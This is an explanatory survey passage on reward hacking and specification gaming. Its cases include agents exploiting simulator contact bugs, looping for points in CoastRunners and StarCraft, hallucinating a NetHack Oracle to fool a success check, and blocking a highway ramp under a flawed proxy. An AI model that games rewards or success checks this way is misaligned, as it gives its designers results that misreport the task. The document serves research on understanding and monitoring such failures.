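Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The box shielded them from the seekers' view, and with unlimited space to run in, they did not need a fort. The penalty removed the incentive to run away, though the simulator still allowed it.

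Hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Benson reports that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward. Tech Monitor (2019), reproducing OpenAI's announcement of that trick, describes it as a way to get a bird's-eye view of the hiders.

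Exploits like these can prevent other discoveries. If hiders had reliably pushed every ramp out of the arena, box surfing would have been impossible. If they had all escaped with a box, there would have been no forts to surf to. So the six stages depended partly on which exploits the researchers removed and which ones happened not to take over.

Baker and colleagues also tried games with food. In one, the hiders had food to protect, and they learned to trap the seekers after about 70 billion samples. If a sample is one step of a 240-step game, that is roughly 290 million episodes, more than twice what the default model needed for ramp defence and not far short of the figure for surfing. So surfing may not have been the only trick that took the agents a long time to learn.

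The rules of ordinary hide-and-seek also seem to allow trapping the seekers. The seekers stand still for the first 96 steps, and hiders could use that time to lock boxes around them, at least when there is only one seeker and enough boxes. But trapping is not among the six stages. Hiders with a working fort may have had too little to gain from trapping them, or they may not have found the strategy in 500 million games.

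## Exploits of physics simulators

The hiders that pushed ramps out through the arena's walls relied on errors in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. Other physics simulators make errors too, because they replace continuous motion with a series of small time steps. Most of these errors are too small to notice, but a program that tries a great many movements and keeps the ones that score well can find the rare movement that makes an error large.

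### How the errors arise

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every body. For each time step of a few milliseconds, it calculates the forces and uses them to update the positions and velocities, a process called integration. The simplest integration methods introduce errors because they treat forces and velocities as constant during the step, although both change.

Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and h the time step. The spring pulls the weight back with an acceleration of −w²x, where a larger w means a faster oscillation. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to integrate, calculates both new values from the old ones:

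x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x

For each unit of mass, the energy is ½(v² + w²x²), which stays constant on a real frictionless spring. To see what happens to it in the simulation, we can put in the new values:

v′² + w²x′² = (v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)² = (1 + w²h²)(v² + w²x²)

The terms −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv cancel, and the remaining terms add up to the old energy multiplied by 1 + (wh)². With w = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the weight's energy grows by 1% per step. After 240 steps, or 2.4 seconds, its energy is about eleven times what it was at the start, although nothing has pushed it.

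The energy gain depends heavily on how fast the spring oscillates. With w = 2, the weight gains only about 10% in energy over the same 240 steps. Shorter steps also reduce the gain, but they take more computing time, and halving h still leaves the faster spring with more than three times its original energy after 2.4 seconds. A remedy that takes less computing time is to calculate the new velocity first and use it to update the position. The energy then fluctuates a little but does not keep growing.

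The spring illustrates one type of flaw, which was not the cause of any hide-and-seek exploit. The tricks with ramps came from contact.

Contact is difficult to simulate because a simple simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each step. A pellet travelling at 20 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can pass through a thin wall between checks. If a check comes when the pellet is partway through, the pellet and the wall overlap, which real solids cannot do. The simulator then has to push them apart at a speed its designers must choose.

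Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined simulated tests of robot policies in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had registered an overlap between the can and the basket wall although the two were not touching.

Across 99 such events, the typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within a single 4-millisecond step, which for that distance requires moving the can at 5.4 metres per second. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 similar positions without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo, with its default settings, in 5%. They traced the false overlaps to a threshold that made PhysX's collision code mishandle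 the small pieces of a thin wall. With a smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

The policies had not exploited this flaw. It usually hindered them, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. But it would have been useful to an agent rewarded for throwing cans as far as possible. Whether a simulator error becomes an exploit depends on the reward as well as the error. It also depends on the simulator's settings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness among the factors that determine which errors an agent can find.

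### Cases from evolutionary search

Many of the best-known exploits come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes published in a journal in 2020. The four cases below all come from evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning.

The oldest example comes from Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), he used a computer to breed populations of several hundred creatures, built from blocks, for tasks such as swimming and jumping. This evolutionary search shaped both their bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints.

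Sims scored the swimmers on their speed through simulated water. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained energy from these errors. This energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The frictionless spring is only a rough model of a twitching limb, but its formula gives an idea of why fast movements would gain more energy than slow ones.

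The jumpers used a different flaw, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Sims patched both flaws, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the intended physics. His video includes "bloopers" that show some of the exploits.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots that had to travel across the ground. To save computation, their simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells. The search produced robots of only a few cells, which were simulated with long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected the overlap by applying an upward force, which gave the robots energy that their own movements had not produced. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers increased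 the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

This exploit has two stages. A small body caused the simulator to use a coarser approximation, and that approximation contained the flaw. A small body is not an advantage in itself, so the researchers would have had to consider both stages together to foresee the exploit.

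In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design the control program for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program decides how much pressure to put on two drums attached to the cable. A good program stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded zero force and no stress.

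The fourth case comes from the development of *NERO*, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve while the game runs. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's engine and let them climb straight up the walls, and the developers had to fix the bug.

Lehman and colleagues give timing for only one of these four exploits, Feldt's, which came early. The stories are therefore good evidence that search finds flaws in simulators, but very little evidence that it finds them late. They also cannot show how common such exploits are, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions.

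### Cases from reinforcement learning

Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which reinforcement learning was part of the method. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with an algorithm that combines policy-gradient training with a search for variety. They wanted a wide range of gaits, which they classified by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. An episode of this standard task normally ends when the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height, but the researchers removed that rule to see what would happen.

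The researchers had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground. The agent learned to fall over immediately and push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The account does not record how far into training this happened. Restoring the height rule would prevent this gait, but the researchers were looking for unusual gaits and had no need to restore it.

Lehman and colleagues report nearly the same discovery from evolutionary search, where a six-legged robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. They consider the gait a legitimate solution. Dharna and colleagues write that the humanoid exploited bugs in its physics engine, but they do not identify any. The causes they describe are the missing height rule and the researchers' mistaken assumption about which gaits were possible.

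Errors in simulated contact are clearer examples of simulator flaws. *Midas* (2022) compared a policy trained in Bullet, a widely used simulator, with one trained in a new simulator that does not let bodies intersect. Both policies learned to handle an object and a container. After 30 rounds of training, many of the Bullet policy's successes involved an object that was partly inside the container's wall. The other policy produced no such overlaps and learned faster. The Bullet policy therefore earned reward for impossible results, but this does not show that training had steered it towards them, because a clumsy policy might also have overlapped the wall often. The comparison also comes from the new simulator's developers, so it is not independent.

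*IndustReal* (2023) dealt with the same problem by changing the rewards and leaving the flaw in the simulator. Its agents learned to insert pegs into holes, a task that can't be simulated quickly without some overlap between the parts. After each episode, a program measured how deeply the parts had overlapped. If the depth exceeded 1 millimetre, the training algorithm ignored the episode's reward. For shallower overlaps, it adjusted the reward according to the depth. This led to less overlap and generally better learning than training without information about overlap.

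### When the simulator is itself a neural network

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a world model learned from recordings. Such a model has no collision code that could contain bugs, but it can mispredict any situation that was rare or absent in the recordings.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller to play a version of the video game *Doom*, in which the player has to survive while monsters shoot fireballs. The training took place entirely inside a world model, a neural network that simulates the game. Dharna and colleagues recount that in early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the controller could also read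 the network's internal state, which made it easier to find ways to manipulate the simulation. They made the exploit harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions. This is another evolutionary case, because the controller was trained with an evolution strategy.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on reinforcement-learning policies trained in simulators that had learned from 10,000 rows of data in which a four-legged robot never fell. Inside the simulators, the policies fell in at most one of 512 episodes. Outside them, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. They had moved into states that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a successful policy. Because the data contained no falls, the simulators predicted that reckless movement was safe, and nothing in training discouraged it.

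### Are these only bugs?

An obvious objection is that these exploits reveal programmers' mistakes and little else. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses this objection using the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Such stories may seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs.

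The objection has considerable merit. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures went on to swim and jump properly. The tricks are also useless elsewhere, as the four-legged robot's 80 falls show. We cannot directly infer what a robot will do in a factory from its ability to gain energy from a rounding error.

The objection explains why the flaw existed, but not why the search used it. Gravity and the force that pushes an overlapping body out of the floor reach the training algorithm in the same way, through their effects on objects' positions and on the reward. To distinguish the flaw from a physical law, a learner would need information from outside the simulation, either about how real objects behave or about what the designers wanted. *IndustReal*'s overlap penalty supplies a little of that information.

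Lehman and colleagues also describe a bug that made a simulated robot arm less capable. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make the arm reach for a target. After they changed the simulator, the search took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and its inertia swung the whole robot round. The search did not distinguish the bug from the intended physics, and it found a way to use the arm's inertia to make up for the disabled motor.

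Krakovna and colleagues reply that the deeper problem is the designers' mistaken assumption about the environment, and that a bug is only one example of this. On this view, fixing a bug corrects one assumption and leaves the others untested. William Punch and a group of physicists encountered this problem when they used a genetic algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled it out. The physicists corrected the model, the search broke another physical law, and the collaboration ended.

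These flaws were easy to recognise. Atoms cannot occupy the same point, and Feldt became suspicious because his brakes performed too well. An exploit that improved a brake by only 5% might have been mistaken for good engineering.

Searches on physical hardware can also find solutions that exploit unexpected properties. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip, without a simulator, to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance fell, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. There was no bug to fix, because the circuit used real properties of the chip that designers normally ignore but that nothing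 in the search excluded.

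## Glitches and scoring loopholes in video games

Many more people spend their free time looking for tricks in video games than in physics simulators, so when a program finds a trick in a game, we can ask whether it was new to human players as well as to the researchers. Often the players knew every part of the trick, and the researchers had only misjudged how much reward it would bring.

### A million points in Q\*bert

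In Q\*bert, an arcade game from the 1980s, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the Atari version and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a form of evolutionary search, instead of policy gradients. It starts from one network with 1.7 million parameters and repeats three steps:

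1. It makes 798 copies of the network and adds different random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Each copy plays one game.
3. It ranks the copies by score and shifts the original network towards the best 50, giving higher ranks more weight.

A copy's weight depends only on its rank. By the paper's formula, the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight, whether it won by ten points or by a million. The noise also stays the same during a game, so any odd habit a copy has lasts until the end.

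One trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the game stayed on the first level while the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this bug occurs.

The network did not trigger the bug reliably. It scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how long it had to wait before its first move. The best network's average of 263,242 points is about what eight games near a million would produce. The selection method may explain why training did not make the trick more reliable. If the 798 copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, more than 200 of them would score near a million in each round. The best 50 would then all have triggered it in their single game, some only by luck.

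The researchers trained two other networks on this game, which averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points in their tests. Neither can have triggered the bug during its test, because a single million-point game among the 30 would have added about 33,000 to the average. Three more runs with a different evolution strategy, originally from OpenAI, ended at 12,775 or less. In total, one of the six runs ended with a network that used the bug.

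The paper does not report when the bug was first used, but it gives some evidence. Each run lasted ten hours on 400 processors, and the researchers saved the first version of the network within two hours. At that point, the three networks averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points, and each got exactly the same score in all 30 of its test games. The bug therefore became common during roughly the last eight hours, though individual copies of the network may have triggered it earlier.

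Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the scores unprecedented, but they do not say whether human players already knew about the bug.

The researchers also found a network that scored well without any bug. When an enemy was right next to it, it jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the move again and again. This was possible because the researchers had let training games continue after a lost life, to allow strategies that span several lives.

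### Circling a lagoon in CoastRunners

An agent playing the racing game CoastRunners found a similar loop. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and used the score as the reward.

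The reinforcement-learning agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It often caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The average human score is a poor measure of how many points people could have scored, because most players were presumably trying to win the race. A player who cared only about points might have circled the lagoon too. OpenAI does not say whether any player did.

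Anyone who played for a few minutes could see that the boat could turn and that the targets reappeared after a while, so there was no hidden affordance in this case. If asked whether a boat could circle in the lagoon, the researchers would surely have said yes, but they failed to anticipate that circling would score more than finishing. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the proxy ranked circling above finishing, the reverse of the true reward's ranking.

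DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it does not have to reach the goal by luck before it can learn anything. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, a designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to a new situation s′ the amount

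γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Suppose that the potential is the percentage of the course completed and that we ignore discounting. A boat that goes from 40% to 45% earns 5 points, and if it goes back to 40%, it loses them again. Any route that ends where it began earns zero in total, so there is no reason to go in circles. The targets in CoastRunners paid out on every lap and never took anything back.

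The game's layout also mattered. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. A designer could have prevented the loop by changing the environment. It still makes more sense to call this a reward flaw, because the lagoon and the targets worked as the game's makers intended, and a reward for finishing the race would have solved the problem without moving either.

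OpenAI suggested that an agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to complete the course, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Both remedies would give the agent information that is missing from the score. OpenAI did not report how far into training the loop appeared, so this case does not show whether such discoveries come late.

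### Two exploits in StarCraft II

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of an army, and the agents have to coordinate their attacks to win. To make learning easier, the designers also rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield points.

The units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that recharge over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the units when they had the chance. As in CoastRunners, the agents earned reward on each round of the loop and lost none between rounds. The designers could have avoided this by subtracting as much reward when a shield recovered as the agents had earned for damaging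 it.

Anyone who plays StarCraft II knows that Protoss shields recharge. The designers had overlooked how this familiar rule would interact with their own reward.

The other exploit depended on the software that connected the agents to the game. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that rewards were rising and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched some battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", where StarCraft II's own computer player took over their units. This player was fairly good, so the agents collected the reward for its victories. The team changed how the software handled the boundary so that the computer player no longer took over.

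Human players could not have known about this trick, because they do not play through the research software. Foerster's account does not make clear whether anyone on the team knew that control would pass to the computer player. If someone did, they apparently did not expect the agents to use it.

#### How closing one option makes another attractive

Suppose agents earn 500 points per battle by exploiting recharging shields, 300 by leaving the field, and 200 by fighting properly at their present level of skill. Agents that have learned the shield exploit expect about 500 points. If they happen to run out of the field, they earn 200 less than expected, so the advantage is negative and training makes running away less likely. The designers then patch the exploit, so that attacking recharged shields earns only 50 points. Once the value function has adjusted, the same accidental escape earns 250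 points more than expected, and training makes it more likely.

Leaving the field earns 300 points both before and after the patch, which only removes a better option. An exploit can therefore remain in an environment for a long time without showing up in the agents' behaviour, because they already have a better option. Researchers who remove that option may then think their fix caused a new problem.

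It is less certain that this happened in the StarCraft experiments. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the designers patched the shield exploit. But Foerster writes that the agents escaped in the team's "first experiments", which did not use reward shaping, and he does not mention a patch. Without a reward for damage, the shield loop would have earned nothing, so leaving the field could have been the agents' best option from the start. The patch may also have been the removal of that reward, in which case the two accounts agree. Either way, which exploit earned the most reward depended on how the designers had set the reward, but we cannot tell from these accounts whether the agents switched from one to the other.

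Both accounts are recollections published about seven years after the challenge was released, and neither includes how much training the agents had completed when the exploits appeared.

### Staying on the early levels of NetHack

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, find an amulet and bring it back to the surface, which players call "ascending". The game generates new levels each time, and a player whose character dies has to start over. Ascending is so rare that an agent rewarded only for ascending would have no success to learn from, so researchers usually use the in-game score as the reward. Players earn points for things like killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

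*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard research version of NetHack, questions whether a reward based on the score is enough to train agents to win.

A competition held the following year showed one way the score can mislead. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that the organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and used the median score to break ties. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score determined the ranking. Some entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. Every entry had to play a rotating cast of characters, and avoiding dangerous monsters helped weak ones, such as the tourist, reach a respectable score. But characters that stayed on the top levels often ran out of food, and many died after fainting from hunger.

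Dharna and colleagues describe staying near the surface as something that "many high-scoring agents learned", but the evidence for that is weak. Hambro and colleagues call it an intentional restriction and write that teams "indulged in" strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress. People had programmed the three best entries overall by hand, so those entries did not learn at all. The best entry in the neural-network category also shows signs of keeping to the first level, but it used a trained network only for fighting. Its team had written the rules for exploring the dungeon, so in this entry, at least, people almost certainly made the decision to stay near the surface.

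Agents trained on the score have tended to go deeper into the dungeon instead of hiding. In the 2020 paper, agents playing a monk, one of the stronger characters, reached a dungeon level of 5.4 on average. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that an agent trained only on the score went down greedily, before it was strong enough for the monsters it would meet there. These results show that the score does not automatically teach an agent to hide. They do not rule out that some trained agents learned to stay put, because the agents in these two papers did not have to play the same mix of characters as the competition entries.

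Human players had long known that a high score and winning don't always go together. Hambro and colleagues mention that some experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible. The minimum for an ascending game is 12,200 points, but the average is 6.98 million, so a very high score normally indicates good play. The winning entry's median score was 5,300, and at that level a program can improve its score without getting closer to the amulet. Researchers still train on the score, but some now measure progress separately, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) does.

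People wrote the rules, at least in the cases we can check, so asking when in training the behaviour appeared makes little sense. Hambro and colleagues do not report this timing for the entries that did learn.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also describe a NetHack exploit that an agent clearly learned. They wanted to give agents some of the common sense that language models pick up from text. They showed Llama 2, a language model, pairs of messages from the game (such as "The door opens.") and asked which message in each pair indicated better play. They used its answers to train a network that gives each message a numerical reward. The agent then learned by policy gradient from a weighted sum of this reward and the ordinary reward for its task.

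One of the tasks was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent received 50 points when the software detected the Oracle next to it, and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded in about 30% of its attempts, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues' later account. When the researchers looked at how it played, however, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It did the following:

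1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate.
3. It found another monster and did not attack, even if the monster attacked first.
4. It stayed close while the hallucination made the monster look like one creature after another, until it looked like the Oracle.

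The software checked what the neighbouring character looked like, not what it was, and declared the task complete.

Waiting to attack matters because each turn gives the agent another chance to see the monster appear as the Oracle. If, for example, the monster took on one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the Oracle would have a 0.25% chance of appearing in a single turn but a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 100 turns. An agent that kills the monster immediately gives up nearly all of those chances.

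Experienced NetHack players know about yellow molds and hallucination, and the game displays the character's condition at the bottom of the screen, so a player would not confuse a hallucinated Oracle with the real one. Dharna and colleagues describe the exploit as previously unknown, and the unknown part was how the research software checked for success. The reward depends on what the agent sees, which is the kind of flaw Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot that covers up messes.

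An agent trained only on the task reward did not find the trick. This is unsurprising, because such an agent gets no reward until it first succeeds, and nothing trains it to stay alive until then. The language model's reward favoured killing monsters and surviving, and an agent trained on that reward alone behaved rather like a sensible human player. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the language model's reward gave the agent new abilities it could then use to exploit the task reward. They call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that cause no trouble separately led to the exploit when combined.

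When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent instead went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. They also tried a version of the task in which success did not count during a hallucination. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate, and they reported no new exploit after closing the loophole.

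These results suggest that the method could learn the intended solution, and that the hallucination was easier or earned more under one version of the reward. Klissarov and colleagues do not say when in training the agent began to eat yellow molds. The trick requires an agent that can survive for thousands of turns, so it is unlikely to have become common at the very start, but their account does not show whether it then spread gradually or all at once.

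## A controlled study of sudden changes in behaviour

We know little about when agents learned their exploits in these games, because the researchers usually found them while working on something else. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to produce exploits. They trained agents on rewards with known flaws, made the agents more capable step by step, and measured how the intended reward changed. Skalse and colleagues believe this was the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking.

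In some settings, a somewhat more capable agent behaved quite differently and earned far less true reward. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water freezing.

### Nine flawed rewards

The study uses four environments:

- a simulated highway, where the agent sets the acceleration of some cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest;
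- a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, where the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules;
- the Atari game Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane over a river;
- a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom the agent gives insulin.

For each environment, the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy. The agents trained only on the proxy. The table shows how the true reward changed as the agents' networks grew.

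| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Penalises acceleration too little | no | |
| Highway | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Highway | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Highway | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Outbreak | Gives too little weight to health | no | |
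| Outbreak | Leaves out political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | no | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine settings, and in four of those five a sharp change of strategy caused the fall. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often flawed rewards cause problems.

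They mainly varied network size, but also tested three other capabilities in one setting each. On the highway, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. In the outbreak, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population. Finer control and more testing both lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. This is slight evidence against the idea that capable agents do worse because they are better at exploiting the proxy, since we would then expect them to earn more proxy reward. The third capability was the number of training steps, which is the most directly relevant to late discoveries.

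### Stopping on the ramp

In the best-known case, the agent controls cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward is based on average commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

Suppose that 20 cars are travelling along the highway at 25 metres per second, and that one more car would slow everyone to 23 by merging. The average speed after merging is 23. If the car stops instead, 20 cars travel at 25 and one at zero, which gives an average of 23.8. More generally, with n cars travelling at speed v, stopping produces a higher average than merging if merging would slow the traffic by more than

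v / (n + 1)

With 20 cars this is about 1.2 metres per second, but with four cars it is 5, so the flaw matters most in heavy traffic. The stopped car's commuting time grows for as long as the simulation runs.

Pan and colleagues attribute the effect of size to more capable agents effectively searching a wider range of policies. This doesn't explain why this particular exploit should need a large network, since even a tiny one can keep a car still. Perhaps the exploit is hard to reach through small changes in policy. A car that hesitates and then merges may hold up traffic more than one that merges promptly, so a little hesitation would earn less reward than either merging well or not merging at all. This is a guess, and the comparison of network sizes cannot confirm it.

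The exploit is reproducible. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on the same proxy with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. The agents' median true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitated human drivers. But the researchers had tuned the training settings to make sure that reward hacking would occur, and they used only one network size for the highway, so their result confirms that agents can learn to block the ramp but doesn't test whether a size threshold exists.

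### What counts as the true reward

In the outbreak setting whose training reward left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before infections had clearly risen. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political cost of imposing rules before people could see a need for them. Some public health officials might still prefer the larger networks' policy.

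The diabetes setting is even more debatable. Pan and colleagues' proxy measured the patient's health risk, and their true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk and raised the cost. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in the same simulator. Their true reward was health, and a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin led to reward hacking. The true reward did fall in Pan and colleagues' experiment, but whether that amounts to misbehaviour depends on which goal the researchers call the true one.

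### The frozen plane in Riverraid

One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Although the proxy discouraged shooting, both rewards rose with network size, because larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by getting further along the river.

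Some agents, however, found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level. The game kept running, so an agent could survive without moving or firing. Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploiting a flawed environment. They classify the stopped car as exploiting a flawed reward, since the highway worked as intended.

This setting counts as one of the four in which the true reward did not fall. The count is based on the overall trend across network sizes, so individual agents can use an exploit without changing the count. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents froze the plane or when in training they started doing so. The bug is therefore good evidence that agents find options their designers did not foresee, but not that they find them late in training.

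### A jump across sizes and a jump over time

The researchers trained a separate agent from scratch for each network in the highway comparison. A chart of the finished agents can therefore show a sharp change in behaviour between two network sizes even if no agent changed suddenly during training. The larger agents may have started blocking the ramp very early, or developed the behaviour gradually over the whole run.

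Conversely, the chart of average rewards could have no cliff even if every agent changed abruptly. Suppose every agent switches to an exploit within a few updates, but at a random point in training. If larger networks tend to switch earlier, the share of agents that have switched by the end of training could rise smoothly with network size.

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training time in Riverraid, using the proxy that underweighted smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward then declined as training continued. This suggests that longer training can make an agent worse, though the decline was gradual, not a sudden change of strategy. The same proxy caused no fall in true reward across network sizes, so testing network size cannot replace testing training time, or the reverse. Training time may have been a late addition to the study, since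 the abstract of an earlier workshop version lists only the other three capabilities.

For anyone who monitors training, it matters whether behaviour changes suddenly with network size or over the course of training. If it changes suddenly with size, tests on a small network may be no help in predicting how a large one will behave, but people watching the large network train might still get plenty of warning. If it changes suddenly during training, the same network can go from safe to unsafe within a day.

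The results over training time are easy to confuse with those across model sizes. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues for plots in which optimising a proxy first raises both the proxy reward and the true reward, then leads to a sudden collapse of the true reward. That description combines the rise and decline from the training-time test with the sharp falls from the comparison of model sizes. Box surfing did appear over time, but the published statistics cannot show how suddenly.

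### Sudden transitions in later work

A sudden jump in ability between model sizes can depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that language models seem to master suddenly at a certain size. On some of these tasks, models of the same size tended either to succeed or to fail depending on the random seed, with few results in between. The odds of success rose continuously with size. If researchers train only one model at each size, their chart will probably show a sudden jump, because few models score between success and failure.

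Laidlaw and colleagues' highway results show a similar pattern when the network size stays fixed and the strength of a penalty for departing from human driving varies. In one version, the median true reward was −54,350 with a penalty coefficient of 0.00001 and −1,150 with a coefficient of 0.00004. At 0.00002, near the threshold, the median was −1,350, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 30,280, so some runs must still have ended with very poor results despite having the same settings as the others.

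*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes another such threshold in training where the reward comes from the model's own assessment of its answers. Above a certain number of training problems, the model came to give the same answer to every problem, and its accuracy fell to chance. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, but the outcome was settled early in each run. A sharp threshold between runs therefore doesn't have to involve a late change within any of them.

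Separating the two kinds of jump requires many seeds at each model size and measurements throughout training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked ten seeds at each of five model sizes throughout training and found sharp improvements at random points. These improvements were in ordinary language abilities, not exploits, but they show that jumps over time are real in at least some networks.

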